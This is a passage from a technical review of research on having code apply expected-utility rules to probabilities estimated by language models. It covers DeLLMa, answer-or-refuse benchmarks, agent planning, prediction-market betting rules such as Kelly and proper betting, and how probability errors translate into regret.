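If the probabilities contributed little, the improvement must come from other parts of the procedure. The chain of prompts also listed unknown factors and rated their likelihood, so those steps alone are not enough. DeLLMa adds the ranking of specific outcomes and the averaging in code.

The number of states made a bigger difference than the probabilities. With GPT-4, going from 16 states to 64 raised accuracy on crops from 60% to at least 70%. Self-consistency used only five answers, but more would hardly have helped because the answers were nearly always the same. A fairer comparison would show the model one sampled state at a time, have it pick a fruit for each, and take the majority vote. The experiments don't include this, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from considering many states and how much from ranking outcomes and computing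 utilities.

The quality of the rankings is also hard to judge. For the final version of the paper, Liu and colleagues added five outside volunteers to the people who compared outcomes. GPT-4 then agreed with the annotators on 68.4% of pairs, Gemini on 65.7% and Claude on 65.3%, and the annotators agreed with each other on 67.0%. GPT-4's rankings are therefore about as good as a typical annotator's, but the annotators disagreed with each other on a third of the pairs.

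A setting in the code can also affect which action wins. According to the instructions for Liu and colleagues' published code, it converts the Bradley–Terry scores with a *softmax*, which replaces each score u with e^(u/T) and divides by the total, where T is a number called the temperature. Suppose one fruit has outcomes with scores of 2 and −2, and another has 0.5 both times. The plain averages are 0 and 0.5, so the second fruit wins. With a temperature of 1, the averages before the division are 3.76 and 1.65, so the first fruit wins. With a temperature of 10, they are 1.02 and 1.05, so the second fruit wins again. A low temperature favours risky actions with a few excellent outcomes. The user has to choose the temperature, which should depend on the farmer's attitude to risk. Choosing it by accuracy on the same 120 instances would inflate the measured accuracy.

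### Later systems

Chen and colleagues tested their own system, DecisionFlow, on the same 240 instances. It has the model list the attributes of each option, weight them by importance, drop the unimportant ones and add up the weighted scores. It has no separate step for sampling states. They took DeLLMa's GPT-4 scores from the original paper and also ran DeLLMa with GPT-4o, a later model:

| Model and method | Crops | Stocks |
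|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct prompting | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4, DeLLMa-Pairs | 70.0% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4, DecisionFlow | 74.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o, direct prompting | 50.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o, DeLLMa-Pairs | 27.5% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o, DeLLMa-Top1 | 44.2% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o, DecisionFlow | 76.7% | 64.7% |

With GPT-4o, DeLLMa did worse than direct prompting on crops and at best slightly better on stocks. This test is the closest thing to a replication, and it failed. The reason could be different settings or how GPT-4o ranks outcomes, but a method that improves decisions should still work with a newer model from the same company.

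DecisionFlow's lead rests on the same two sets of results, so it deserves the same caution. With GPT-4o, it scored 76.7% on crops when it kept the three most important factors for each fruit, 52.5% with two, and 59.2% with all of them. Chen and colleagues report these scores for the same instances, so the choice of three may suit this particular season. Some of their baseline scores also differ between tables. The chain of prompts with GPT-4o, for example, scores 56.7% on crops in one and 31.7% in another.

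Results for the smaller models support the suspicion that luck plays a large part. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer, scored 60.0% on stocks with direct prompting, more than twice GPT-4's score and almost as high as GPT-4's score with DeLLMa. A small model is unlikely to be that much better than GPT-4 at predicting the stock market. It probably just tended to pick a stock that did well in December 2023.

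In one of the errors that Chen and colleagues describe, the model correctly calculated a score of 1.26 for one medical strategy and 1.17 for the other, then chose the second. This is a good argument for leaving the last step to code, since code that picks the maximum cannot make this mistake.

Deng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *PlanU*, criticise DeLLMa for ignoring feedback. It makes one decision from one set of forecasts, so they consider it unsuitable for tasks with several steps. In one of their tests, a model has to stack blocks, and each move has a 20% chance of failing, after which the original plan may no longer work. PlanU therefore searches through possible sequences of actions and updates its estimates with the rewards it receives. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit of DeLLMa, along with its small number of options and its restriction to two subject areas.

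*LAMDA*, published in the journal *Decision Analysis*, addresses another weakness, the assumption that all factors are independent. It prompts a model to turn a written description into an *influence diagram*, a chart of the decisions, uncertain facts and goals, with arrows showing which depend on which. The system checks the diagram and has the model regenerate faulty parts. On a new collection of typical decision problems, LAMDA made better decisions than models working alone or with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers also applied it to discussions in which disease control experts planned for a hypothetical pandemic. They expect people to review and refine the diagrams, which is easier than checking 64 sampled states because a missing arrow is easy to see.

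A fair repeat of the crop and stock tests would need new data, because current models may have learned the 2022 fruit revenues and December 2023 stock prices in training and could answer from memory. It would also need to cover many seasons and months, since more combinations of the same seven options add hardly any new evidence.

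## Results on refusing, repeated tasks and betting

Researchers have also tested decisions about whether to answer a question, what to do next in a repeated task, and how much to bet on an event. These tests used far more separate cases than DeLLMa's, which covered a single season and month. The systems divide the work between model and code in different ways, so not all of their results are evidence about the kind of wrapper described so far.

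| Test | Source of the probabilities | Source of the payoffs | Who makes the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering or refusing | Model | Stated in the prompt | Model, in a separate prompt |
| Booking a meeting | None (model reports which details are present) | None | Code |
| Finding a person | Code, from a database | None | Code |
| Searching for an answer | Model, text similarity or both | None (fixed threshold) | Code |
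| Simulated coding task | Model | Minutes of work | Code |
| Customer support | Counts from past cases | Customer's turns | Code, with the model as a fallback |
| Betting | Model | Market prices | Code |

### Answering or refusing

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* tested six models from 2024 on 3,252 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Refusing scored 0. In the harshest setting, a right answer scored +1 and a wrong one −8, as in the sample outputs described earlier, so the threshold for answering was an 8/9 probability of being right. In the mildest, a right answer scored +8 and a wrong one −1, which put the threshold at 1/9. A random guess is right a quarter of the time, so a model should answer every question in that setting.

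One version put the question and the scoring in a single prompt. Another used a chain of three prompts: the model answered the question, then stated its confidence in that answer, and then decided whether to answer or refuse, given its confidence and the scoring. The table shows the average scores of the six models, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

| Questions | +1/−8, one prompt | +1/−8, three prompts | +8/−1, one prompt | +8/−1, three prompts |
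|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing exams (MedQA) | −0.57 | −0.16 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 57 academic subjects (MMLU) | −0.36 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | −3.47 | −1.31 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Splitting the task helped at high stakes, most of all on GPQA. But even with three prompts, all six models scored below 0 on GPQA at high stakes. Refusing every question would have scored 0, so a user would have done better to ignore the models.

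Overconfidence explains much of this. With three prompts, the models' GPQA answers were right 47.5% of the time, so answering a question lost 3.7 points on average (0.475 − 0.525 × 8). At a stated confidence of 0.95, as in those sample outputs, the expected result is instead a gain of 0.55 points, so the model answers.

Because the last step was a prompt rather than code, some of the loss could also come from poor reasoning about the payoffs. Only half of the GPQA decisions in the three-prompt version included an expected-value calculation. However, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the calculation 98% of the time and still scored −0.05 and −0.41. Code could have done little to improve their decisions without better confidence estimates. Code might have helped GPT-4o mini, which calculated expected values in only 10% of cases and scored −0.97.

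GPT-4o also did worse when the penalty was smaller, scoring −0.05 on GPQA with a penalty of 8 and −1.12 with a penalty of 4. It must have refused almost every question at a penalty of 8, since answering them all would have scored about −3.5. At a penalty of 4, the confidence threshold for answering drops from 0.89 to 0.80, and its score implies that it answered most questions. GPT-4o therefore probably often stated a confidence between 0.80 and 0.89 on questions it got right about half the time.

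At low stakes, the models lost points by refusing to answer questions when even a guess was worth making. The researchers recommend removing the option to refuse in such cases. A wrapper can do this before it calls the model, because the payoffs and the number of options are enough to determine that answering is better.

The models handled payoffs much better in pure gambles than when answering questions. In one setting, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6 to 42% of the GPQA questions. When the researchers replaced the questions with a pure gamble, such as guessing which of four boxes holds a prize, the models declined 93 to 99% of the time. Listing the three steps in a single prompt did not consistently improve results, so the separate calls seem to matter.

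The researchers also compared asking the model for its confidence when it saw only its answer and when it also saw the reasoning behind it. Including the reasoning made the confidence less well calibrated, and showing only the answer gave the better final score in 10 of 12 comparisons. A wrapper can leave out the reasoning without extra work.

Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, showed the same pattern on GPQA. At the highest stakes, three prompts raised o3-mini's score from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23, but both still scored worse than if they had refused every question.

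### Acting or gathering information first

Refusing ends the task, but in many systems the alternative to acting is to gather more information and decide again. Sun ran three experiments on such decisions, mainly with Granite 4 Micro, a small IBM model. In each experiment, the model chose its next action in one version, and code chose it in the other.

The scheduling system described earlier had to book a meeting from a request that lacked up to four details. It succeeded in every run when code chose its actions. When Granite chose them instead, the success rate fell from 100% with at most one missing detail to 75% with two, 60% with three and 10% with four. The model often tried to book too early, especially when a request referred vaguely to "Jack's usual time".

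Granite reported which of the four details the user had given. If all four were there, the code made the booking; otherwise it asked for the rest. The code also never retried a failed booking without asking a question first. The experiment is good evidence for leaving the last step to code, but it doesn't test expected-utility maximization, because the code used no probabilities or utilities.

In the second experiment, the system had to find one person in a fictional organisation of 200 from a partial description. It could ask for another attribute, look up a candidate, or reject a candidate and try the next. Code used the database to calculate the two scores that guided these choices, so the model supplied no probabilities. In the hardest scenario, the code succeeded in all 20 runs, while the model succeeded in 35%, even when its prompt described how to decide.

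That comparison is unfair because a failed lookup could also rule out other candidates, and the model's prompt omitted this information even though the code tracked it. The result therefore mainly shows the value of tracking which candidates have been ruled out. Sun also added ten people to the database to create the scenario.

The third experiment is closest to a wrapper. The system started with three text passages and had to decide whether they contained the answer to a question or whether to fetch three more, which it could do twice. In one version, Granite output a confidence that the passages contained the answer, and the code stopped searching if the rescaled figure was at least 0.8. By the threshold formula, this cutoff treats stopping too early as roughly four times as bad as searching unnecessarily.

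Sun's most informative group contains 50 questions whose answers appeared only after one or two more searches. When the model chose for itself whether to search again, it ended up with the answer for 14% of them, compared with 88% when code applied the threshold to its confidence. (The paper's text gives 12% and 86%.) In 28 of the model's 44 failures, it wrote that the passages didn't contain the answer but stopped searching anyway.

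The size of the gain is less informative about the quality of the probabilities, because Sun defined the group so that code that always searched twice would find all 50 answers. A simple measure of text similarity, which needs no language model, reached 90%, and combining it with the model's confidence reached 94%. On questions whose answer was already in the first three passages, the model's confidence led to fewer unnecessary searches, with an average of 0.62 compared with 1.12 for text similarity.

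### Planning several steps ahead

Sun's rules look only at the present situation. To judge whether a test or a search is worth its cost, code also has to consider what it would do afterwards. The standard tool for this is a *Markov decision process*. It lists the situations that can arise, the moves available in each, the cost of each move, and the probability of each situation that could follow. The lowest expected cost of finishing the task from a situation x is

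V(x) = min over a of [c(x, a) + Σ p(x′ | x, a) · V(x′)]

Here c(x, a) is the cost of move a, x′ is a situation it can lead to, and the sum is over all such situations. The solver starts from the end of the task, where V is 0, and works backwards. If moves can lead back to earlier situations, it repeats the calculation until the values stop changing.

Suppose a coding agent has written a fix that has a 0.7 probability of being right. If it submits a wrong fix, the rework takes 30 minutes. The agent can first test the fix in 5 minutes to find out whether it is right, and repairing a wrong one then takes another 10. The expected time lost is 0.3 × 30 = 9 minutes for submitting now and 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 8 minutes for testing first, so V is 8.

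Before writing the fix, the agent could spend 4 minutes reading more of the code, which would raise the probability of a correct fix to 0.9. The expected time lost would then be 0.1 × 30 = 3 minutes if it submits without a test and 6 minutes if it tests first. The best plan is to read and then submit without testing, which has an expected total of 4 + 3 = 7 minutes, compared with 8 without the reading.

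Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, tested such a solver on a simulated coding task with 46 situations. They knew the true probabilities, so they could calculate the expected cost of any way of deciding. Claude Opus 5.5 read a one-page description of the task and estimated the probabilities of each move's outcomes, and code then computed the best plan:

| Who chose the moves | Minutes per task |
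|---|---|
| Solver with the true probabilities | 29.9 |
| Solver with the model's estimates | 29.9 |
| Model, after reasoning | 32.2 |
| Model, quick judgement | 33.0 |

The solver did as well with the model's estimates as with the true probabilities, since an error in a probability matters only if it changes a choice. Tasks took 8 to 10% longer when models chose the moves themselves. Their choices matched those of the solver with the true probabilities in 59% of situations when they reasoned first, and in 54% when they answered quickly.

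This is the most direct evidence in favour of a wrapper, because models supplied the probabilities in one condition and made the choices in the other. But Claude wrote the simulated task, including its true probabilities, so another Claude model may have found them unusually easy to estimate. The reasoned choices came from Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, so the wrapper's measured advantage over them may be too large. The researchers also gave the solver a complete list of situations, which someone building a wrapper for a real task would have to work out.

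### Repeated tasks with probabilities from past cases

Vatsa and Eiers' larger experiments don't test elicited probabilities. In the main one, an agent helps a simulated customer whose phone has one or more faults. Vatsa and Eiers set the probabilities by counting how often each fault occurred in past cases. Among 1,013 customers who couldn't send picture messages, for example, 750 were abroad with roaming switched off, so the code used a probability of 0.74. They measured the effort of each check by the number of turns it took the customer.

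Code then carried out the plan and called the model only when the code couldn't interpret a reply. With this code, Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, solved 109 of 114 cases, up from 33. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 110 on its own and 112 with the code, which reduced the average number of model calls per conversation from 16.9 to 0.25.

The code helped mainly because it made every relevant check, while Qwen alone often handed the customer to a human too early. Little of the gain came from choosing the best order for the checks. On another set of 114 cases, Qwen solved 102 with the calculated order, 103 with the order in the company's guide and 97 with a random order.

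The calculation mattered more for ordering stock, where the code used past demand and deliveries without a language model. The code scored 0.625, compared with 0.538 for the best published method. Vatsa and Eiers attribute about half of its advantage over a standard ordering formula to better forecasts and half to a better decision rule.

In three other areas the method gained little:

- *Failed software tests at Mozilla.* The code had to decide whether to rerun a test, have a model read the log, ignore the failure, undo the change or ask a person. On the 169 failures with complete records, it cost $14.16 per failure. Rerunning the test once and then asking a person cost $13.23, and so did letting Qwen decide with the same prices and probabilities. The difference between the code and the simple rule could easily be chance.
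- *Fixing bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library.* The agent solved 19 of 63 attempts with the code and 14 without it. A rule that stopped it at the first passing test also solved 19, though the code used 20% less text. Most of the work was writing the fix, and the code couldn't help with that.
- *Customer service for shops.* The code brought no clear improvement on either of two benchmarks, on which the models already solved most tasks.

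The Mozilla data do show that probabilities are worth using. When the code treated the likelier explanation of each failure as certain, it cost $32.79 per failure, more than twice as much as when it weighed both explanations. In the simulated coding task, the agent got stuck in loops when it took the same shortcut, which raised the average time to 239 minutes.

The Mozilla study also shows how a simulation can make code look better than it is. For most failures, nobody had rerun the test often enough to know what every choice would have cost, so Vatsa and Eiers simulated the missing results. One of four similar versions of the code had the highest cost on real outcomes but the lowest in a simulation that used that version's own assumptions about the tests. They therefore don't count the simulated savings as evidence.

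### Betting on prediction markets

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs $0.50 and a model gives the event a probability of 0.60, the expected profit is $0.10. The price is the decision threshold, so code should buy if the probability is above it and bet against the event if it is below. Markets are a good test of a wrapper because the payoffs are in money and the price is itself a strong forecast to compare with the model's.

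Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on prediction markets, records AI forecasts alongside the market prices at the time and the eventual outcomes, so code can turn the forecasts into simulated bets. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* that every model on one leaderboard of this kind lost money, although several had forecast more accurately than the market.

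The best-known rule for deciding how much to bet is the *Kelly rule*, which maximizes the expected logarithm of the bettor's wealth. This is expected-utility maximization with a utility function under which every doubling of wealth adds the same utility. For a yes-or-no event with price q and probability p, the bettor stakes a share (p − q)/(1 − q) of their money, or 20% in the example above. If several outcomes are possible, the bettor can get the same result by dividing all the money among them in proportion to their probabilities.

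The rule treats the forecast as true. Gu and colleagues show with an event that has three possible outcomes how this can go wrong:

| Outcome | Price | Forecast | True probability | Contracts per $1 of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.8 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.32 / 0.10 = 3.2 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.4 |

The forecast is slightly closer to the truth than the market prices, with a total squared distance of 0.918 compared with 0.980. But the expected payout is 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 3.2 + 0.80 × 0.4 = 0.72, so the bettor loses an average of 28 cents per dollar bet. The forecast is more accurate than the market for A, but it gives C, the most likely outcome, even less probability than the market does.

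The example depends on measuring accuracy by squared distance. By the other measure used earlier, the average of −ln(p), the forecast is worse than the market, scoring 2.73 to the market's 2.09. The market's score minus the forecast's, −0.64, is also the expected change in the logarithm of a Kelly bettor's wealth. Over a series of such bets, the bettor's money would roughly halve with each bet. If a forecast beats the market by this measure, the Kelly rule has a positive expected profit, at least without fees. A builder who wants to use the rule should therefore compare the model with the market on −ln(p) rather than on the Brier score.

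Gu and colleagues propose a rule that fits the Brier score, one of a family of rules they call proper betting. It buys 2(p − q) contracts on each outcome, so the bet grows in proportion to the disagreement with the market. A negative number is a bet against the outcome. Without fees or price changes, the expected profit is

(market's squared distance from the truth) − (forecast's squared distance from the truth) + (squared distance between forecast and market)

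In the example, the expected profit is 0.980 − 0.918 + 0.078 = $0.14. The last term is never negative, so a forecast closer to the truth than the market always has a positive expected profit. Gu and colleagues prove that any rule with this guarantee is essentially the same as theirs.

The guarantee does not hold for betting only on the outcome with the largest gap between forecast and price, as a simple expected-profit rule might. In another example, the forecast is again closer to the truth overall than the market prices are. The outcome with the largest gap has a price of 0.10, a forecast of 0.61 and a true probability of 0.05, so the bettor loses half the stake on average.

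### Returns in simulated and real betting

To compare the rules, Gu and colleagues used 94,453 forecasts by 18 models for events on the betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket. In the simulation, the code bought at the actual prices, including the gap between buying and selling prices, but its bets were assumed not to move those prices. The table shows five of the better forecasters, two of which are GPT-5.5 with different prompts. The accuracy column gives each forecaster's advantage over the market on the Brier score, so a positive number means it was more accurate than the market. The returns for the last three rules are calculated from the differences that Gu and colleagues report.

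| Model | Accuracy against market | Proportional to gap | Kelly-style weights | Largest gaps only | Full Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.0076 | +39% | +15% | +9% | −100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.0039 | +29% | +12% | +2% | −100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.0033 | +27% | +11% | +4% | +1,247% |
| GPT-5.5, prompt B | −0.0059 | +17% | +8% | +4% | −100% |
| GPT-5.5, prompt C | −0.0056 | +7% | +5% | −2% | −100% |

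The full Kelly rule lost all the money with four of the five models. Its huge gain with GPT-5.6 Sol is too uncertain to mean much. Gu and colleagues attribute the losses to the rule's sensitivity to miscalibrated probabilities. A bettor who stakes everything according to the forecast can lose it all on one outcome to which the model assigned zero probability. The "Kelly-style" version avoids this danger by using similar weights to divide a fixed budget among many bets.

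GPT-5.5 made simulated profits even though its forecasts were less accurate than the market's, but the gain with prompt C could be chance. A less accurate forecaster can still profit because a bet only has to be on the right side of the price. If the price is 0.50 and the true probability is 0.60, a forecast of 0.90 is much further from the truth than the price, but buying is still profitable on average.

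Most of the 18 models lost money. One version of GPT-5.2 had an expected calibration error of only 0.013 over 11,789 markets and still lost 4.4%. A well-calibrated model can lose money because market prices may be equally well calibrated and reflect more information.

Gu and colleagues also created artificial forecasters that were all better or all worse than the market by the same margin. Under three proper betting rules, the better ones gained 31 to 49% and the worse ones lost 21 to 83%. The choice of rule made much less difference than whether the forecasts beat the market, though losses were smallest with the rule based on the logarithmic score.

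An agent based on Gemini 3 bet real money on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours, the agent reviewed the open markets, and code adjusted its holdings with the rule based on the Brier score. It traded in 129 markets, paid $26.31 in fees and turned $200 into $360.67, a return of 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%, so a few bets produced much of the profit.

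The trial shows that the rule can work with real fees and prices, at least for small bets that hardly move the market. One account over less than a month can't prove a lasting advantage, and Gu and colleagues don't claim that it does. They also didn't run a second account with the same forecasts and a different rule, so the trial can't show how much of the profit came from the code's bet sizing.

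## When a wrong probability changes the choice

Suppose the shipment's true probability of loss is 0.10. Insuring it then has an expected utility of 9,400, and leaving it uninsured has an expected utility of 9,000. If the model outputs a probability of 0.50, the code still chooses insurance, so the error of 0.40 doesn't reduce the firm's expected utility. If the model outputs 0.04, the code leaves the shipment uninsured, and an error of only 0.06 reduces expected utility by 400.

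The firm's regret, the value it loses by not choosing the best action, is therefore 400. There is regret only if the report and the truth fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold, which is 0.06 for this firm:

| True probability | Reported probability | Error | Code's choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Insure | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | Insure | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Go uninsured | 400 |
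| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | Go uninsured | 400 |
| 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Go uninsured | 100 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Insure | 100 |

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, give an exact formula for choices between two actions. With the two error costs from earlier, it becomes

regret = |p − p*| × (c_FP + c_FN)

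if the threshold p* lies between the report and the true probability p, and 0 otherwise. For the shipment, this is 0.04 × 10,000 = 400. The reported probability doesn't appear in the formula. It determines whether there is a loss, but not how large the loss is.

A report that is too high costs the firm at most 600, the price of insurance it didn't need, while one that is too low can cost up to 9,400, if the shipment was certain to get lost. When a precaution is cheap compared with the loss it prevents, low reports therefore deserve more suspicion than high ones. But if a model reported 0.50 for every shipment, the firm would waste 400 on each one whose true probability of loss was 0.02.

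### The most an error can cost

Vatsa and Eiers prove a limit that also covers choices among more than two actions, as long as they depend on a single yes-or-no event. It uses the *slope* of each action, which is how much its expected cost rises as the probability of the event goes from 0 to 1. Insuring costs 600 whatever happens, so its slope is 0. Going uninsured costs nothing if the shipment arrives and 10,000 if it is lost, so its slope is 10,000. If r is the reported probability and p the true one, then

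regret ≤ |r − p| × (largest difference between two slopes)

and the regret is 0 unless a threshold lies between r and p.

For the report of 0.04, the limit is 0.06 × 10,000 = 600, and the actual regret is 400. For the report of 0.50, the limit is 4,000, but the actual regret is 0 because no threshold lies between 0.10 and 0.50.

The regret is 400, below the limit of 600, because going uninsured looks 200 better at the reported probability. At 0.04, going uninsured has an expected cost of 400, while insuring costs 600. Correcting the probability to 0.10 adds 600 to the expected cost of going uninsured and leaves the cost of insuring unchanged, so going uninsured becomes worse by 600 − 200 = 400. The code only picks an action that looks at least as good as the others at the reported probability, so this initial advantage is never negative and the regret can never exceed the limit.

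Vatsa and Eiers illustrate the result with the failed software tests at Mozilla. Ignoring a failure loses 120 minutes of a developer's time if the fault is real, undoing the change loses 60 minutes if it isn't, and asking a person takes 15 minutes either way. Ignoring has the lowest expected loss when the probability of a real fault is below 0.125, undoing when it is above 0.75, and asking in between. If the correct probability is 0.5, a report of 0.3 doesn't change the choice. If the correct probability is 0.7, a report of 0.8 makes the code undo the change instead of asking, which raises the expected loss from 15 minutes to 0.3 × 60 = 18.

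They found what looks like this error in their own system. The code undid the change in the 71 validation cases where it assigned the highest probabilities to a real fault. The fault was real in 51 of them (72%), just short of the 75% needed to justify undoing the change. After they calibrated the weight that the code gave each piece of evidence, the system's cost on real outcomes fell from $16.18 to $14.16 per failure.

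The threshold probably explains only part of this improvement. At 72%, undoing a change uses about 17 minutes of a developer's time instead of 15, a difference worth roughly $2. Such cases made up about a third of the validation failures, so fixing them all would save well under $1 per failure on average. The rest of the improvement must come from other decisions, such as whether to rerun a test, or from chance. Also, 51 out of 71 is too small a sample to show the true rate was below 75%.

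### Accuracy and regret

A builder might expect the model with the better Brier score to make the better decisions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a known identity that shows when this is true:

(r − y)² = 2 ∫₀¹ cost(r, y, t) dt

Here y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and t is a decision threshold. A false alarm has a loss of t, and a missed event has a loss of 1 − t. The squared error is therefore twice the average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so the Brier score measures decision quality for someone who faces every threshold equally often.

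The firm always faces the same threshold. With insurance at 600 per shipment, it should insure when the probability of loss is above 0.06. For shipments with a true probability of 0.10, a model that always reports 0.50 has a much worse Brier score than one that always reports 0.05, but it leads the firm to insure, which is the right choice. The model that reports 0.05 leads the firm not to insure, which costs it an average of 400 more per shipment. If insurance cost 3,000, the threshold would be 0.30, and the first model would waste 2,000 per shipment while the second would lead to the right choice.

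Shi and colleagues' experiment shows how far probabilities can shift with little harm. A simulated robot arm has to push a cube past an object that it must not touch. A small language model estimates the probability of each possible outcome, and the robot pushes only if the total probability of a collision or a fall is below a fixed threshold. At first, the model's estimates of this total were off by an average of only 2.4 percentage points in layouts it had not seen before.

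The researchers then used the Bradley–Terry formula to train the model on comparisons in which a judge picked whichever of two outcomes was closer to what had happened. An outcome can win such comparisons without ever happening, and the training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability to outcomes that never occurred in the simulated cases. With the old threshold, the robot rejected more of the safe pushes. It lost about 3% of the value of a successful push per decision, compared with using a model trained on the same comparisons by a method that accounted for the judge's rule. When the researchers removed four physically impossible outcomes from the list, about 29 points still moved, but the loss fell below 1%.

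### Splitting the regret

A model that makes the choice itself can lose utility even if its probability is right, because it may choose an action that the probability doesn't support. Sun and colleagues separate this loss from the loss due to wrong probabilities. Let U(a) be the expected utility of action a under the true probabilities, and consider three actions:

- a_best, the best action under the true probabilities
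- a_report, the best action under the reported probabilities
- a_model, the action that the model chooses itself

Written in terms of utility, the split is

regret = U(a_best) − U(a_model)

belief loss = U(a_best) − U(a_report)

optimization residual = U(a_report) − U(a_model)

The belief loss and the residual add up to the regret. Here are three cases for the shipment, all with a true probability of 0.10:

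| Reported probability | Model's own choice | Belief loss | Residual | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | Go uninsured | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.04 | Go uninsured | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 0.04 | Insure | 400 | −400 | 0 |

A wrapper always takes a_report, so its residual is zero and its regret equals the belief loss. The residual is therefore what a firm gains by having code apply the rule instead of letting the same model choose. The gain is 400 in the first case and zero in the second. In the third, the code does harm because it replaces a good choice with one based on a wrong probability.

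A residual can be negative because the model used information in its choice that its reported probability didn't reflect. Yamin, Tang and colleagues found such information in models' medical decisions. Two errors can also cancel out. A model that underestimates the risk of loss but is too cautious may still buy the insurance. Code removes the caution but still uses the low probability, so it may decline the insurance.

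A builder can estimate the residual without knowing the true probabilities. For many past shipments, the builder records the model's own choice and the code's choice, then calculates what each would have cost given what happened. The difference between the two average costs is the estimate. The belief loss is harder to measure, because the builder can't tell from a record of outcomes which choice was best for each shipment.

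### Which models lose through beliefs and which through the rule

To measure both parts, Sun and colleagues generated data with known true probabilities. Each prompt lists past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no outcome, and asks about a new case. The true probability depends only on how many of the features the new case has, and ranges from 0.02 to 0.98. In separate conversations, the models estimated the probability and made decisions at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

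The researchers divide each regret by the largest possible loss in a single case. For the shipment, that loss would be 9,400, so a regret of 400 would count as 0.043. With no features or one, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no regret when they reasoned before answering. The table shows some of the results with five features. The last two columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

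| Model | Reasoning | Regret when the model chooses | Belief loss (regret with code) | Residual (gain from code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | medium | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | medium | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | none | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | high | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 |
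| Llama 4 Scout | on | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | none | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

Without reasoning, most of the utility that GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.6 lost came from misapplying the expected-utility rule. Applying the rule in code would remove about three quarters of GPT-5.4 Mini's regret and two thirds of Qwen's. With reasoning, most of the loss came from errors in the probabilities, which code cannot fix. The reported probabilities are averages of five answers, so a wrapper that asks for each probability only once might do worse than the results in the table.

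Gemini 3.5 Flash is the exception, because hand-coded maximization would raise its regret from 0.016 to 0.026. The 95% interval for its residual only just excludes zero, and the study covers 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting, so one result like this could be chance.

A second analysis makes chance less likely. The prompts don't specify that only the number of features matters, so a model could reasonably look for past cases with exactly the same features as the new one. When Sun and colleagues treated the frequencies in those matching cases as the true probabilities, the regret of GPT-5.5 with reasoning fell to almost nothing, so much of its apparent belief loss came from interpreting the data differently. Gemini's regret fell to about 0.004, but its belief loss stayed at about 0.024, because its decisions followed the matching cases much more closely than its reported probabilities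 did. If the matching cases are the right standard, using code to choose actions from Gemini's reported probabilities would multiply its regret by about six.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.5 can apply the rule when given its own reported probabilities without the data and asked only for the decisions. With medium reasoning effort, all of its decisions matched the rule's. When it had to work from the data in a separate conversation, 98.4% matched. The small residual in the table therefore probably comes from a difference between the probability the model reports and the one it acts on, rather than from calculation mistakes.

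Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 made the decision implied by its reported probabilities only 87 to 90% of the time, even though the task was just to compare two expected costs. Giving it the probabilities hardly helped. Yamin and colleagues found that small open models do worse.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect of reasoning in a task where the model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activations and its values from its moves, then measured how much value each move lost relative to the best move under those beliefs. Reasoning reduced the average loss from 0.47 to 0.27, although the estimated beliefs became less precise. These numbers are rough because the fitted values predicted fewer than half of the model's moves, but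 they fit the pattern that reasoning helps models act on their beliefs more than it improves the beliefs.

As models improve, having code apply the rule helps less. For a strong model that reasons, the gain is already close to zero and can be negative, while the belief loss remains. For cheap models that answer without reasoning, the code can still prevent most of the loss.

The way developers train a model matters too. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, either to report accurate probabilities or to make good decisions. In a task about issuing hail warnings, they measured how much each kind of training reduced the model's own regret and its belief loss:

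| Training | Reduction in regret when the model chooses | Reduction in belief loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | 0.024 | 0.125 |
| Good decisions | 0.184 | 0.020 |

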